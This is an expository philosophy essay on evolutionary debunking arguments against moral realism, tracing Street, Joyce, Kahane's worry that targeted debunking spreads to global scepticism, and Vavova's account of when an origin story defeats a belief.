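# The scope of evolutionary debunking arguments: Kahane and Vavova on which moral beliefs they can undermine

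## What an evolutionary debunking argument claims

An evolutionary debunking argument starts from the evolutionary origin of a belief and concludes that people are not justified in holding it. The argument does not show that the belief is false. The usual targets are moral beliefs, such as the belief that parents owe more to their own children than to strangers. Some versions target evaluative beliefs in general, a wider class that includes any belief about what is good, bad or a reason for something.

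The worry goes back to Charles Darwin. In *The Descent of Man* (1871), he traced the moral sense to social instincts inherited from ape-like ancestors, and he accepted that a different ancestry would have produced a different conscience. If people grew up under the same conditions as hive-bees, he wrote, unmarried females would "think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers", mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering. Mogensen (2014), in *Evolutionary debunking arguments in ethics*, describes how Victorian reviewers reacted badly to this example. Frances Cobbe protested that Darwin had reduced conscience to a "provincial prejudice", and an anonymous critic in *The Edinburgh Review* feared that the doctrine would destroy society if it became popular.

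Mainstream moral philosophers long ignored, for the most part, whether evolutionary explanations of morality undermine moral beliefs. As late as 1996, Ronald Dworkin called it "plainly mistaken" to think that a Darwinian explanation of moral concern would have sceptical implications. Mogensen gives Sharon Street and Richard Joyce much of the credit for changing this. Their best-known statements of the debunking argument both date from 2006.

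### When the origin of a belief matters

The reasoning has a simple skeleton, which Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, set out roughly as follows:

- Causal premise: X explains why S believes that p.
- Epistemic premise: X is an off-track process.
- Conclusion: S has no justification for believing that p.

Kahane calls a way of forming beliefs "off track" when it fails to track the truth about their subject. Wilkins and Griffiths, in *Evolutionary debunking arguments in three domains*, gloss this as insensitivity, meaning that the process produces beliefs regardless of whether they are true. Kahane's example is someone who flips a coin to decide whether to believe that p. A process can also be off track without being random. A doting mother who would admire her son whatever he did is entirely predictable, but her admiration is just as far off track. On some theories of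 justification, the coin-flipper may keep her belief as long as she doesn't know where it came from. Kahane holds that no plausible theory allows her to keep believing as before once she finds out.

An obvious objection to debunking arguments is that they confuse causes with reasons, a mistake called the genetic fallacy. Kahane takes the objection seriously and tests it on Karl Marx, who, according to one medical hypothesis, had hidradenitis suppurativa, a painful skin disease said to cause self-loathing. Even if the disease caused Marx's views on alienation, it would be absurd to reject them on that ground alone; a critic has to find fault with the reasons he gave.

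So the causal premise must be that an off-track factor explains the belief in a way that leaves no room for any process that does track the truth. It isn't enough for such a factor to appear somewhere in the belief's history, since one always does. Einstein might never have taken up physics had he been a better musician, but that doesn't count against relativity. Marx's disease fails this test if it merely drew his attention to something he had independent grounds to believe, or if it first led him to the belief but he then found good reasons that sustained it. It passes only if it also drove his search for reasons, so that what looks like justification is rationalisation.

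Even then his reasons might happen to be good ones, and a reader could adopt them. Kahane grants this, but he distinguishes whether a belief *is* justified from whether it *could* be. In ethics, we often run out of reasons that could justify a belief. The belief that pain is bad in itself, for example, does not seem to rest on any further principle. It rests on an intuition, a judgement that strikes people as true without their deriving it from anything else. If the origin of the intuition discredits it, the belief may have no other justification. A debunking argument can therefore do more damage to a basic moral conviction than to a theory supported by many arguments.

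### Undermining is not refuting

The epistemologist John Pollock distinguished two ways in which new information can remove a person's justification for a belief. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the belief is false. An undermining defeater, which Pollock called "undercutting", casts doubt on the grounds for the belief without giving a reason to think it is false. Mogensen gives the example of a researcher who learns that somebody tampered with the data behind her hypothesis. She has lost her reason for believing the hypothesis but has learned nothing that counts against it.

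Debunking arguments supply undermining defeaters. If I learn that I believe p only because of a coin toss, that is no evidence for not-p, since coin tosses aren't reliably wrong either. Kahane allows that debunking p may improve the *relative* standing of not-p. But belief in not-p may have a debunking explanation of its own, in which case both beliefs are undermined. A philosopher who discredits an opponent's intuition still has to find support for her own view.

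### Why realism looks most exposed

The evolutionary version of the argument replaces X with evolution. Its premises are that people believe some evaluative proposition because they have an intuition in its favour, that evolution explains the intuition, and that evolution does not track evaluative truth. The last premise appears to assume that there is an objective evaluative truth that evolution could fail to track.

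In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Street (2006) defines realism as the view that at least some evaluative truths hold independently of all our evaluative attitudes, which include desires and feelings of approval as well as considered judgements. Kahane calls this view objectivism. The word "all" matters because an anti-realist can also agree that people make moral mistakes. She might hold that a person has whatever reasons he would recognise after making his judgements coherent, and he can easily be wrong today about what those are. But she denies that any evaluative truth is independent of the whole set of attitudes that people hold or would hold on reflection.

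On her view, evolution helped to shape the attitudes, and the attitudes determine what is true, so there is no independent truth that evolution could have led us away from. Realists hold that there is such a truth. Kahane concludes that debunking arguments have force only against realists, though Mogensen reports that Joyce, among others, doubts whether the assumption of realism matters. Koon (2021), in *The Epistemology of Evolutionary Debunking*, defines moral realism to include further claims, among them that moral statements express beliefs and that some of them are true.

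This need not threaten beliefs about cliffs and predators. Wilkins and Griffiths point out that an animal that acts as if the world is a certain way tends to succeed when the world is that way, so selection for success also produces a good deal of accuracy. Debunkers say moral belief has no comparable link between success and truth.

### Street's dilemma

Street's first premise is that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value. Part of her evidence is that, across times and cultures, people count the fact that something would help them survive as a reason for it, put their own children before strangers, return favours, and shun or punish those who harm them. They could in principle have held the opposite values, but creatures that did would have left few descendants. Street thinks selection acted on cruder tendencies to feel that a situation calls for some response,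 which chimpanzees seem to share, rather than on full judgements such as "one ought to help those who help you". Those tendencies then shaped what people came to judge once they had language and could reflect. If humans had evolved more like lions, with males who felt that circumstances demanded killing another male's young, human morality would presumably be different.

The realist must now say how this influence relates to the independent truths she believes in.

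Suppose the realist says that selection's influence on our values has no relation to the evaluative truths. Then selection has pushed human values about as wind and tides push a boat whose owner wants to reach Bermuda. The boat would get there only by luck, and Street infers that most of our evaluative judgements are probably false. This conclusion is stronger than that of Kahane's schema, which is only that the judgements are unjustified.

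Perhaps reflection can correct for evolution's influence on our values. Street agrees that reflection has changed human values a great deal. But she replies that we reflect on values by testing some evaluative judgements against others, so if evolution contaminated our original judgements, it also contaminated the ones we use to test them. This reply depends on the contamination having reached nearly all of our evaluative judgements. If some escaped, and people could tell which, reflection could start from those.

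The realist may instead say that there is a relation. Street argues that the only one available is that selection favoured ancestors who could grasp evaluative truths, much as it favoured fast cheetahs. She calls this the tracking account and treats it as a scientific hypothesis that competes with the "adaptive link" account. On the adaptive link account, judgements about reasons spread because they connected circumstances to useful responses, as a reflex connects a hot surface to the withdrawal of a hand. Ancestors who judged that they should care for their offspring tended to do so, and so left more offspring. This explanation does not depend on the judgement being true.

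Street prefers the adaptive link account partly because it is simpler, but her better point is that the tracking account leaves it obscure why grasping moral truths would have been useful. Grasping a truth is not always useful. Most organisms would gain nothing from detecting electromagnetic waves of the lowest frequencies, and would spend resources on the organs needed to do it. An organism that fails to notice a predator may be eaten, but an irreducibly moral truth poses no such danger, so the realist has to explain why noticing it helped. The tracking account also has trouble with the widespread tendency to treat outsiders worse than members of one's own group, which the adaptive link account easily explains. Many people now think it is wrong to treat outsiders this way, so the tendency can hardly have evolved because it tracked a moral truth.

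Some realists respond by identifying moral facts with natural facts, which have effects and which an animal might well benefit from noticing. Street answers that people would have to rely on the same evolved judgements to work out which natural facts are the moral ones, so the dilemma arises again for their views about that. Other realists suggest that moral insight is a by-product of some other ability, just as the capacity for astrophysics is a by-product of abilities that evolved for other reasons. Street replies that such a specialised capacity is unlikely to be a pure accident, and that if it grew out of a more basic grasp of moral truth, the realist has to explain how that basic grasp evolved.

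Street is no sceptic. She finds the sceptical result far-fetched and gives up realism to avoid it.

### Joyce's genealogy

Joyce's argument in *The Evolution of Morality* (2006), which does not pose a dilemma, starts from a genealogy, an account of how the moral sense evolved in the human lineage. This account does not have to assume that any moral belief is true. In the passages that Kahane quotes, Joyce observes that the scientific literature contains no background assumption that anything was actually right or wrong in the ancestral environment. By contrast, it would be hard to explain why people believe in predators without assuming that predators exist.

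Joyce adds that the argument works only if the genealogy does not refer to moral facts under another description. If wrongness were identical to some natural property, such as a tendency to wreck cooperation, a genealogy that referred to that property would also refer to wrongness. Joyce thinks that no such identification succeeds. He concludes that moral beliefs are "products of a process that is entirely independent of their truth", and that we have no grounds for holding them or their opposites.

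The evolutionary explanation of our moral beliefs makes no reference to moral truth, and the debunker infers that the process that formed them is independent of it. This inference needs the most scrutiny. Mogensen argues that it confuses ultimate causes, which lie in evolutionary history, with proximate causes, which operate within a person's lifetime. A complete explanation of a belief includes both, so moral truth could be absent from the ultimate causes and still be among the proximate ones.

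Joyce confines his scepticism to morality because he thinks only moral claims purport to bind people whatever their attitudes. His scepticism leaves ordinary practical reasons intact, and these may include reasons to keep moral talk going as a useful fiction. He has also been fairly cautious about the argument's strength. In his *Preçis of The Evolution of Morality*, he advocates the evolutionary thesis only provisionally. Joyce (2013), in *Irrealism and the Genealogy of Morals*, judges that the most promising debunking argument is a modest one that tries to shift the burden of proof.

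### Does it matter which story is true?

Street attaches a similar caveat to her evolutionary claims, which she calls speculations. Kahane thinks a debunking argument can still work if its particular evolutionary story about kin or reciprocity is wrong, as long as *some* such story is likely to be true.

A debunking argument can also appeal to genetic drift instead of adaptation. In drift, a trait becomes common through chance differences in who survives and reproduces, especially in small populations. Kahane argues that a critic who tried to rescue a moral intuition by showing that it arose by drift would make matters worse, since drift resembles the coin flip even more closely than selection does. He compares the critic to someone who defends free will by proving that our choices are random. Mogensen would go further and base the whole argument on contingency. Whales have horizontal tail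 flukes because they descend from land mammals whose spines flexed up and down, and horizontal flukes are no better for swimming than a fish's vertical tail. If human morality reflects accidents of ancestry in the same way, Darwin's example of the bees is more central to the argument than the question of what moral beliefs were selected for.

Vavova (2014), in *Evolutionary Debunking of Moral Realism*, likewise says that the particular empirical claim can be replaced, but she distinguishes two things "off-track" can mean: that evolution does not aim at moral truth, and that it misses it. Levy and Levy, in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science*, object that she and Kahane pass over the biology too quickly. They say that setting the details aside is legitimate only on the assumption that some suitable story is available. Isserow, in *Evolutionary hypotheses and moral skepticism*,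 notes that debunkers have traditionally relied on a "how-possibly" story, an account of how the moral faculties might have arisen. Levy and Levy's objection seems right to the extent that a debunker still needs some story, even if she can replace one with another, and every story that remains plausible has to be off-track.

She also has to know how many beliefs the evolutionary explanation covers. Joyce targets moral beliefs, and Street targets all evaluative beliefs as realists understand them. Other philosophers use the same schema against a few intuitions they distrust and expect the rest of their ethics to survive, although Kahane doubts that the argument can be limited in this way. Mogensen finds that even those who agree that evolution debunks something disagree about whether people have any access to moral truth free of evolved bias. The scope problem, which divides these philosophers,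 is whether a debunking argument can undermine the beliefs it targets and no others.

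## Kahane: why an argument against some moral beliefs spreads to others

Moral philosophers usually aim debunking arguments at a particular opponent. Disputes about what is right or good often end in a clash of intuitions, with neither side able to offer further reasons, and learning where an intuition came from seems like a way to break the deadlock. Utilitarians have been especially keen on this approach. They hold that people ought to do whatever produces the most well-being, counting everyone's equally. Critics object that this conflicts with strong moral intuitions, but the objection fails if the origin of those intuitions discredits them.

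### The targeted arguments

One of Kahane's examples concerns a runaway trolley that is about to kill five people. Many people think it acceptable to divert the trolley so that it kills one person instead, but wrong to push someone in front of it to save the five. Joshua Greene suggests that "up close and personal" violence has been around long enough for selection to give people a strong aversion to it, whereas indirect ways of killing are too recent to trigger that response. Peter Singer adds that it can't matter morally whether a way of killing became possible a million years ago or two hundred years ago. Greene concludes that deontology, the family of theories on which some acts are wrong even when they would do the most good, is "a kind of moral confabulation".

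Greene makes a similar argument about distance. People who would help a suffering child in front of them ignore children far away. If the only reason is that our ancestors could not interact with distant people, Greene finds it uncomfortable to say both that an accident of evolution has made him insensitive to distant suffering and that his failure to relieve it is perfectly justified.

Stuart Rachels and Torin Alter apply the argument to self-interest. They point out that animals that care more about themselves tend to leave more offspring, so people would feel that they had a special reason to care about their own pain and death whether or not they had one. Kahane applies their point to Roger Crisp's claim that, given how much people disagree about values, we should be most confident that it is rational to care about one's own good.

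Kahane's first objection is that these arguments have force only against realists, a limit that people who use them tend to overlook. One odd result is that someone who converted from anti-realism to realism might have to give up a Kantian ethics for a utilitarian one, although she had learned nothing new about ethics itself. Another is that an anti-realist critic of utilitarianism such as Bernard Williams could ignore Greene and Singer altogether. Vavova denies that debunking requires realism. But even if Kahane is right, this objection only reduces the number of people the arguments work against. A utilitarian could still use them against a realist opponent.

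### From partiality to the badness of pain

The greater danger is that the utilitarian's own beliefs have the same kind of origin. Singer suspects, for instance, that common views about abortion and euthanasia are a legacy of two thousand years of Christianity. Kahane points out that Nietzsche, who thought Christianity had distorted Western morality much more deeply, would have counted Singer's utilitarianism among the distortions.

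Greene's argument about distant children has the same weakness. If evolution explains why people don't care about distant children, it also explains why they care about nearby ones. People could then be consistent by helping everyone or by helping nobody, and Kahane thinks the evolutionary considerations favour helping nobody. He gives an egoist a speech modelled on Greene's: an accident of evolution has made me sensitive to other people's suffering, and nevertheless my sacrifices for them are perfectly justified. This should sound as uncomfortable as Greene's version.

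Reversing the argument undermines Greene's position, which depends on the belief that we ought to help others. It does not establish egoism, though, because debunking a belief does not justify its opposite.

A utilitarian might answer that evolution gave people concern for those near them and that reason then extended it to everyone. Singer has similarly argued that selection can explain altruism towards kin and towards those who return favours, but not impartial altruism, which isn't adaptive. Kahane replies with the example of a man who is strongly motivated to spend all his time counting the blades of grass in his backyard. A critic tells him that there is nothing special about his own grass, and that if he should count any, he should count all the grass in the world. The critic is right that the man's distinction is arbitrary, but if counting the grass in one backyard is pointless, so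 is counting all of it.

The example shows that applying a concern consistently can't justify it if it was unjustified to begin with. It doesn't show that concern for others is like counting grass. A utilitarian could answer the argument by finding a justification for impartial concern that doesn't depend on evolved sympathy, as Singer later tried to do.

Retreating to self-interest doesn't help the egoist, since Rachels and Alter's explanation of self-concern is at least as plausible as any explanation of altruism. The utilitarian and the egoist also both need beliefs about what makes a life go well or badly. These include the beliefs that pleasure is good and that pain is bad, which Kahane thinks are among the most obvious candidates for debunking. To use Street's example, a creature that enjoyed the feeling of its bones breaking would leave few descendants. Kahane asks whether utilitarianism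 is "merely half-hearted scepticism".

### Why the global argument leaves no room for targeted use

Street and Joyce both apply the schema globally, but Street gives up realism, while Joyce accepts moral scepticism and would keep morality as a useful fiction. Kahane traces this difference to two prior disagreements, about how widely realism applies and what kind of claim it is. Joyce accepts realism only for moral language, while Street's target is realism about everything evaluative. Joyce also takes realism to be a claim about what moral language means, whereas Street takes it to be a substantive view that has to cohere with the rest of what we value, so she can reject it for its sceptical consequences.

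Kahane adds a version of the debunking argument that neither Joyce nor Street makes. If realism is a claim about meaning, as Joyce thinks, but covers all evaluative language, as Street's opponents think, the argument leads to total evaluative scepticism. Street can't avoid this by rejecting realism for its unwelcome consequences, and Joyce can't appeal to practical reasons for keeping morality as a fiction, because nobody could justifiably believe that there are reasons to do anything.

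A utilitarian cannot use debunking against a rival on any of these versions. Total scepticism removes the justification for her evaluative beliefs as well as her opponent's, and Joyce's moral scepticism does the same for their moral beliefs. If moral talk is a fiction, or if Street is right and realism is false, there is no independent truth that her opponent's intuitions could have failed to track. So she has to resist the global argument, and she has to do it by disputing the causal premise, because she herself relies on the other premise, that evolution does not track truths about value.

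That premise has a weakness. Street says that evolutionary influence has thoroughly "saturated" our evaluative beliefs, and Kahane asks whether this means all of them, most of them or just many. Unless it means all, the sceptical conclusion doesn't follow directly. A global debunker might say that we can't trust any of these beliefs because we can't tell which are contaminated. But Kahane thinks this would justify only suspending belief temporarily while we looked for a way to tell, and rough criteria already exist. Street uses them when she picks out beliefs that seem especially easy to explain in evolutionary terms. Evaluative beliefs also vary widely between and within cultures, which makes it very implausible that every one of them has a straightforward evolutionary explanation. If evolution has influenced some beliefs more than others, and we can roughly judge how much, the right response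 would be to lower our confidence in each in proportion.

The global debunker can reply that she does not need a direct evolutionary explanation of every belief. She needs only to show that later influences, including culture and reflection, did not correct the distortions evolution introduced. Kahane leaves open whether anyone can show this. He adds that the debunker must show that we cannot find new justifications for our evaluative beliefs, since otherwise the scepticism might not last.

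Lowering confidence in proportion would make evolution count against some beliefs more than others, which might seem to be what targeted debunkers want. But this is a problem for utilitarians, because evolution would count most heavily against the beliefs it explains most easily, including the belief that pain is bad.

Kahane ends with three possibilities. Debunking arguments might undermine none of our evaluative beliefs. This would be so if anti-realism were true. It would also be so if evolution explained none of these beliefs or had tracked the truth about value, but he finds neither of these plausible. The arguments might instead undermine all of our evaluative beliefs, as they would if the global argument succeeded, but then they would be useless for settling disputes within ethics. Or they might undermine only some. Targeted debunkers have to assume this, and he calls the assumption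 precarious because nobody has shown how to stop a targeted argument from becoming a global one. Even if somebody did, he expects that the arguments would undermine "very many" evaluative beliefs, including some of our most basic convictions. He speculates that whatever survived would be "more Nietzsche than Singer", perhaps an ideal of human excellence that gave no weight to pleasure, health or the avoidance of pain. He regards the continued piecemeal use of debunking arguments as utterly implausible.

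Kahane's conclusion about "very many" beliefs is stronger than his argument supports. He judges how much evolution can probably explain from a handful of prominent cases. We can test his conclusion by examining the most careful attempt to separate the beliefs that debunking arguments undermine from those they don't.

### Universal benevolence

The nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick ended *The Methods of Ethics* in despair over what he called the dualism of practical reason. It seemed rational to promote one's own good and also rational to promote everyone's, but the two conflict. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer (2012) argue in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason* that their reply to Street in defence of objectivity in ethics also resolves the dualism in favour of impartiality.

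De Lazari-Radek and Singer concede to Street that evolution explains, and so discredits, most moral beliefs, including the belief that we owe more to our own relatives. But they make an exception for the principle of universal benevolence, which holds that one individual's good matters no more than another's from "the point of view of the universe". Jaquet (2018) explains their reasoning in *Evolution and utilitarianism*: people who acted on this principle would sometimes sacrifice their most vital interests for strangers, so selection can hardly have favoured believing it. They think we grasp the principle by reason, much as we grasp mathematical truths. The capacity to reason evolved because it was useful, and it then allowed people to discover some truths that were not useful. If this is right, at least one moral belief is free of the evolutionary influence that Street describes.

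Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, grants all this for the sake of argument. But as de Lazari-Radek and Singer admit, a principle that everyone's good matters equally gives no guidance until we know what is good for people, so it can't guide us if evolution discredits our beliefs about well-being. They respond that if no theory of well-being escapes debunking, this shows only that none has an advantage over the others in that respect. Kahane compares them to members of a cult who disagree about what makes their leader great and then discover that all their views came from brainwashing. The members should conclude that they have no reason to think him great at all, rather than go back to arguing about which view is right.

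Evolutionary debunking threatens some theories of a good life more than others. Evolution easily explains why people think pain is bad, but it doesn't easily explain the view that a good life consists of ascetic contemplation or celibate communion with God. A utilitarian who relied on debunking might therefore have to promote asceticism for everyone and stop regarding suffering as bad.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer could try to exempt the belief that pain is bad. Kahane argues that each way of doing so also rescues partiality:

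- They could deny that the belief has an evolutionary explanation. But a disposition to favour oneself and one's kin is useful only in a creature that also has some view of what is good for them. If selection produced partiality, it must have produced it in a package with beliefs about pain and death. Their case against partiality therefore presupposes the explanation they would be denying.
- They could say that reason independently confirms that pain is bad. Many people say the same about partiality. If those people are only hearing the voice of evolution, the same may be true of everyone who is sure that pain is bad.
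- They could simply assume that pain is bad when they assess the challenge, as third-factor replies do. Then a defender of partiality may assume that partiality is justified.
- They could abandon realism. The belief about pain would be safe, but so would beliefs about partiality. Universal benevolence would also be harder to defend if moral truth depended on human attitudes, which are far from impartial.

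The point about packages is the most damaging of these because it draws only on de Lazari-Radek and Singer's own argument. However, it assumes that selection produced a belief about pain rather than just an aversion to it.

### Is pain a special case?

De Lazari-Radek and Singer questioned that assumption in their book *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014). They argue that the way pain feels is enough to make creatures avoid it, so believing that pain is bad brings no reproductive advantage. Jaquet objects that masochists and ascetics show that the feeling isn't always enough. He also notes that most people feel disgust at incest, which already motivates them to avoid it. By the same reasoning, he argues, evolution wouldn't explain the belief that incest is wrong, which de Lazari-Radek and Singer want to debunk.

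His other objection seems to me stronger than the one about masochists, who are rare.

Even if selection favoured only an aversion to pain, the belief that pain is bad could be a by-product of that aversion, and so would still come from a process that doesn't track moral truth. Street thinks that selection generally acted on crude tendencies rather than full judgements, so utilitarians who exempted by-products would have to exempt most of the beliefs they want to discredit.

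The same book contains a more promising reply. According to Delon's *Strangers to ourselves*, de Lazari-Radek and Singer hold that our beliefs about pleasure and pain have different grounds from our other moral beliefs, because we have "direct acquaintance" with these states and so with their value. Katz (2008) had already argued that it is hard to see how Greene's kind of debunking could discredit a person's apparent perception that her own suffering is bad. If this reply works, it breaks the symmetry Kahane relies on. Nobody is directly acquainted with the rightness of favouring one's own children, so partiality can't be defended in the same way.

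Kahane anticipated the reply in a footnote, where he distinguishes between knowing by introspection that one is in pain, or what the pain is like, and knowing in the same way that the pain is bad. A debunker can accept the first kind of knowledge and add that evolution would dispose people in pain to believe that their state is bad, so the belief could seem like something they observe even if it weren't. It is also unclear how introspection could reveal the kind of necessary truth about value that de Lazari-Radek and Singer believe in. *Against meta-ethical hedonism* raises the same difficulty for anyone who thinks that the value of pleasure is something over and above pleasure itself. None of this commits Kahane to doubting that pain is bad. In *Pain, Dislike, and Experience*, he argues that its badness can be objective and due to how it feels.

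A naturalist, who doesn't treat value as something over and above the natural world, can more easily defend the belief that pleasure is good. *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism* takes this approach, and Delon describes a version by Neil Sinhababu that compares introspection to eyesight, a generally reliable way of forming beliefs. Delon replies that introspection is much less reliable than it seems, drawing on Nietzsche's view that people are strangers to themselves. But people can be badly wrong about their motives without being wrong about whether agony feels awful. Kahane's distinction is harder to answer, because it applies even if introspection is accurate about the feeling.

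Bramble (2017), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments and Our Shared Hatred of Pain*, challenges the evolutionary explanation of our hatred of pain. Street and Kahane assume that injury already caused our ancestors pain and that selection then favoured those who hated the feeling. Bramble suggests that early creatures may instead have hated pain before injury caused it, and that selection then favoured those that happened to feel pain when injured. Something else would then have to explain the original hatred, and a realist can say it was a response to the fact that pain is bad. On this account, the belief that pain is bad is among the hardest to debunk.

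Bramble recognises that the hatred of pain and its link with injury might have evolved together, in which case the debunking explanation would succeed. He thinks this unlikely because animals could then have evolved to hate any other feeling instead, whereas pain seems to deserve hatred. This step is weak because the debunker also claims to explain why pain seems to deserve hatred. Bramble's alternative also requires very simple animals to have responded to a fact about value, which is the kind of tracking account that Street found obscure.

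Jaquet tries to save utilitarianism without special access to value. He proposes realism about morality and anti-realism about well-being, so that pain is bad for people because they dislike it, while the principle of universal benevolence is true whatever anyone's attitudes are. Kahane had considered only the option of giving up realism entirely. Jaquet supports the division with Peter Railton's point that it would be alienating to suppose that something could be good for a person who would never find it at all attractive, even if she were rational and aware. It is not similarly odd to think that an act is wrong whatever the agent wants.

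This is probably the best option for a utilitarian who wants to keep using debunking arguments, but it creates a problem for de Lazari-Radek and Singer. Jaquet says that prudential duties, like prudential value, depend on a person's attitudes. If so, debunking arguments can't undermine those duties, and Sidgwick's conflict between self-interest and impartial morality seems to return.

Crisp has disputed whether evolution explains egoism any better than it explains universal benevolence. He argued that selection should instead produce something closer to concern for kin. Singer and de Lazari-Radek (2016), in *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism*, reply that looking after oneself normally increases reproductive fitness, while sacrificing one's own interests to help strangers normally reduces it. They now call their argument "persuasive but not decisive".

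The exchange resumed in 2025, when a journal devoted a special issue to Singer's work. In *Foreword to the Special Issue of Ethics & Bioethics (in Central Europe)*, Singer (2025) declined to answer his critics in detail and invited younger philosophers to do so. In the same issue, Crisp (2025), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason* (a title reused from 2012), still maintains that egoism can resist debunking at least as well as benevolence can. Yet he has become more doubtful about self-interest. If one of two outcomes contains more happiness and they are otherwise the same, he thinks no reasonable person could deny that there is reason to prefer the happier one. If they differ only in whether he or someone else does better, he is more inclined to debunk his preference for himself.

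Crisp accepts that evolution produced both benevolence and self-interest, so his reason for trusting benevolence more has little to do with evolution. A concern for value seems to him a more secure basis for rational judgement than a concern for who receives it. Kahane had remarked that if philosophers could show on such grounds that partiality is mistaken, they would not need to appeal to evolution. Crisp also assumes that happiness is valuable, one of the beliefs Kahane thinks a consistent debunker would have to give up.

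## Vavova: what an origin story must show to defeat a belief

Kahane's schema goes straight from the premise that a belief has an off-track origin to the conclusion that nobody is justified in holding it. Vavova (2014), in *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking*, asks what justifies that step. To get from "evolution has influenced our evaluative beliefs" to "we cannot rationally maintain them", a debunker needs a general principle about when people have to give up a belief. Vavova finds two candidates in Street's writings, and argues that the claim about evolution contributes to the argument under only one of them.

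### Two principles

Street compares someone who learned a fact about President Hayes at school with someone who believes it because of a hypnotist. Teachers try to pass on true beliefs about history, but there is no reason to expect hypnotists to do so. Street thinks evolution is like a careless hypnotist. Vavova calls the principle behind this comparison No Good. Under this principle, a person who has no good reason to think a belief is true cannot rationally keep it.

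Many realists reply that they have excellent reasons. Evolution led people to believe that pain is bad, and pain *is* bad, so on this point evolution led them to the truth. Street calls such replies "trivially question-begging". Vavova also finds them suspicious, and compares them to the reasoning of a dogmatist who knows that p, infers that any evidence against p must be misleading, and so ignores it. To rule out such replies, the debunker must require good reasons to be independent of the belief under challenge and of the evidence and arguments for it. Vavova finds this independence requirement plausible, but notes that debunkers rely on it without defending it.

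No Good and the independence requirement together prove too much, because they lead to scepticism about everything without any premise about evolution. Suppose someone asks whether the senses generally lead to true beliefs. She may not use any belief that came from the senses, which excludes all of science, including the theory of evolution. She can test her eyes against her ears, but only while she trusts her ears. If she has to set aside every sense at once, she has nothing left to test them with, and by No Good she must give up her beliefs about the world around her. The same demand then applies to everything else she believes.

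Street might answer that perception passes a weaker test, because the evolutionary explanation of its accuracy relies on perception but is more than a bare assertion that perception works. But a debunker who says this has relaxed the independence requirement, and a realist can ask to relax it for moral beliefs too. In *Belief Pills and the Possibility of Moral Epistemology*, Sinclair describes how people could start from tentative beliefs about ordinary objects such as boulders, work out how they detect them, and use what they learn to correct some of those beliefs. He sees no reason to forbid the same procedure in ethics.

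Vavova recommends that the debunker use the principle Good, on which a person who has good reason to think a belief mistaken cannot rationally keep it. No Good requires the believer to show that a belief is in good standing, whereas Good requires the debunker to produce evidence of error. It isn't enough for the debunker to demand an explanation "and watch us squirm". The independence requirement still applies to both sides. The believer may not use the challenged belief to dismiss the evidence, and the debunker can hardly rely on a belief while arguing that it is probably false.

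Roger White has objected that independence requirements lead to general scepticism. Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, replies that only principles like No Good do so. Her main example is the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961. He later noticed that Oxford-trained philosophers of his generation tended to accept the distinction between analytic and synthetic truths (roughly, those that hold by meaning alone and those that depend on the world), while their Harvard contemporaries tended to reject it despite knowing the same arguments. Cohen thought the two universities were equally good, so he had a reason to suspect he was mistaken. That reason did not depend on his opinion of the distinction, and it did not require questioning everything else he believed.

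### The optometrist and the sceptic

In her survey article, Vavova draws the same contrast through two people who might challenge someone's belief that a wall is green. An optometrist says that tests suggest the person has blue-green colour-blindness. A sceptic, who has done no tests, says that all the senses might be deceiving us. The optometrist's evidence makes error more probable, whereas the sceptic points to a possibility of error that was there all along.

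In *Irrelevant Influences*, Vavova imagines a friend who remarks that the two of you might be brains in vats. She then imagines a friend who confesses to having flipped a coin yesterday to decide whether to put your brain in one. The error is equally outlandish in both cases, but the confession should worry you much more because it puts the chance of error at 50%.

Vavova wants the debunker to resemble the optometrist, and she sets three tests for this:

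- The argument must be empirical, resting on a claim about where the beliefs came from.
- It must be targeted, threatening the moral beliefs of realists and leaving other beliefs alone.
- It must be epistemological, concluding that people lack moral knowledge and not that there are no moral truths.

Hopster (2018) disputes the view that the empirical details hardly matter. He points out in *Evolutionary arguments against moral realism* that Street and Michael Ruse both rely on substantive claims about how moral judgements evolved.

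One of Street's arguments fails the first two tests. She argues that there are infinitely many coherent systems of values, including some on which plants matter more than people, and that only one of them is right. The odds that it is mine are therefore extremely low. My only evidence that it is mine begs the question, so on this argument I can't conclude that my system is right.

Vavova finds this argument persuasive, but it isn't empirical. The low odds come from counting possible systems of values, and they would be just as low if humans had no evolutionary history. The argument also isn't specific to values. There are many coherent sets of beliefs about physics and history, and at most one of them is right, so the argument works equally well against everything a person believes.

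A variant of the argument adds the claim that moral beliefs have causes but moral facts cause nothing, so it would be a coincidence if those causes led us to the truth. Vavova (2021), in *The Limits of Rational Belief Revision*, answers that this variant could be made with any causes of moral belief, not just evolutionary ones. It also threatens mathematical beliefs, if numbers cause nothing, and it does not apply to realists who think moral facts have effects. She adds that the original argument needs something like the principle of indifference, a controversial rule that assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when there is no reason to favour any of them.

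These points show that the argument from many systems belongs to an older family of sceptical challenges, but they don't refute it. A realist who has answered the evolutionary debunker might still have to answer this argument.

### From influence to error

The version of the debunking argument that Vavova thinks can pass all three tests has four premises:

- Realism: moral truths do not depend on anyone's attitudes.
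- Influence: evolutionary forces have influenced our moral beliefs.
- Off-track: those forces favour fitness, not moral truth.
- Gap: the fitness-enhancing beliefs and the true moral beliefs come apart.

The conclusion, which she calls Mistaken, is that we have good reason to think our moral beliefs are mistaken.

Influence by itself doesn't count for or against a belief, since a good teacher influences beliefs too. Adding Off-track still doesn't establish Mistaken, because selection also favored beliefs about predators for their usefulness rather than their truth, and there the useful beliefs and the true ones largely coincide. According to Gap, they don't in ethics. For example, having as many babies as possible may enhance fitness, but hardly anyone thinks morality requires it.

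As worded, Gap could hold even if true and adaptive moral beliefs diverged only slightly. If only one true moral belief in a hundred failed to be adaptive, it would be hard to infer that the other ninety-nine were suspect. Vavova acknowledges that Gap comes in different strengths, and the debunker needs a strong version. The central question in Vavova's dilemma is whether the debunker can establish any version without relying on moral beliefs.

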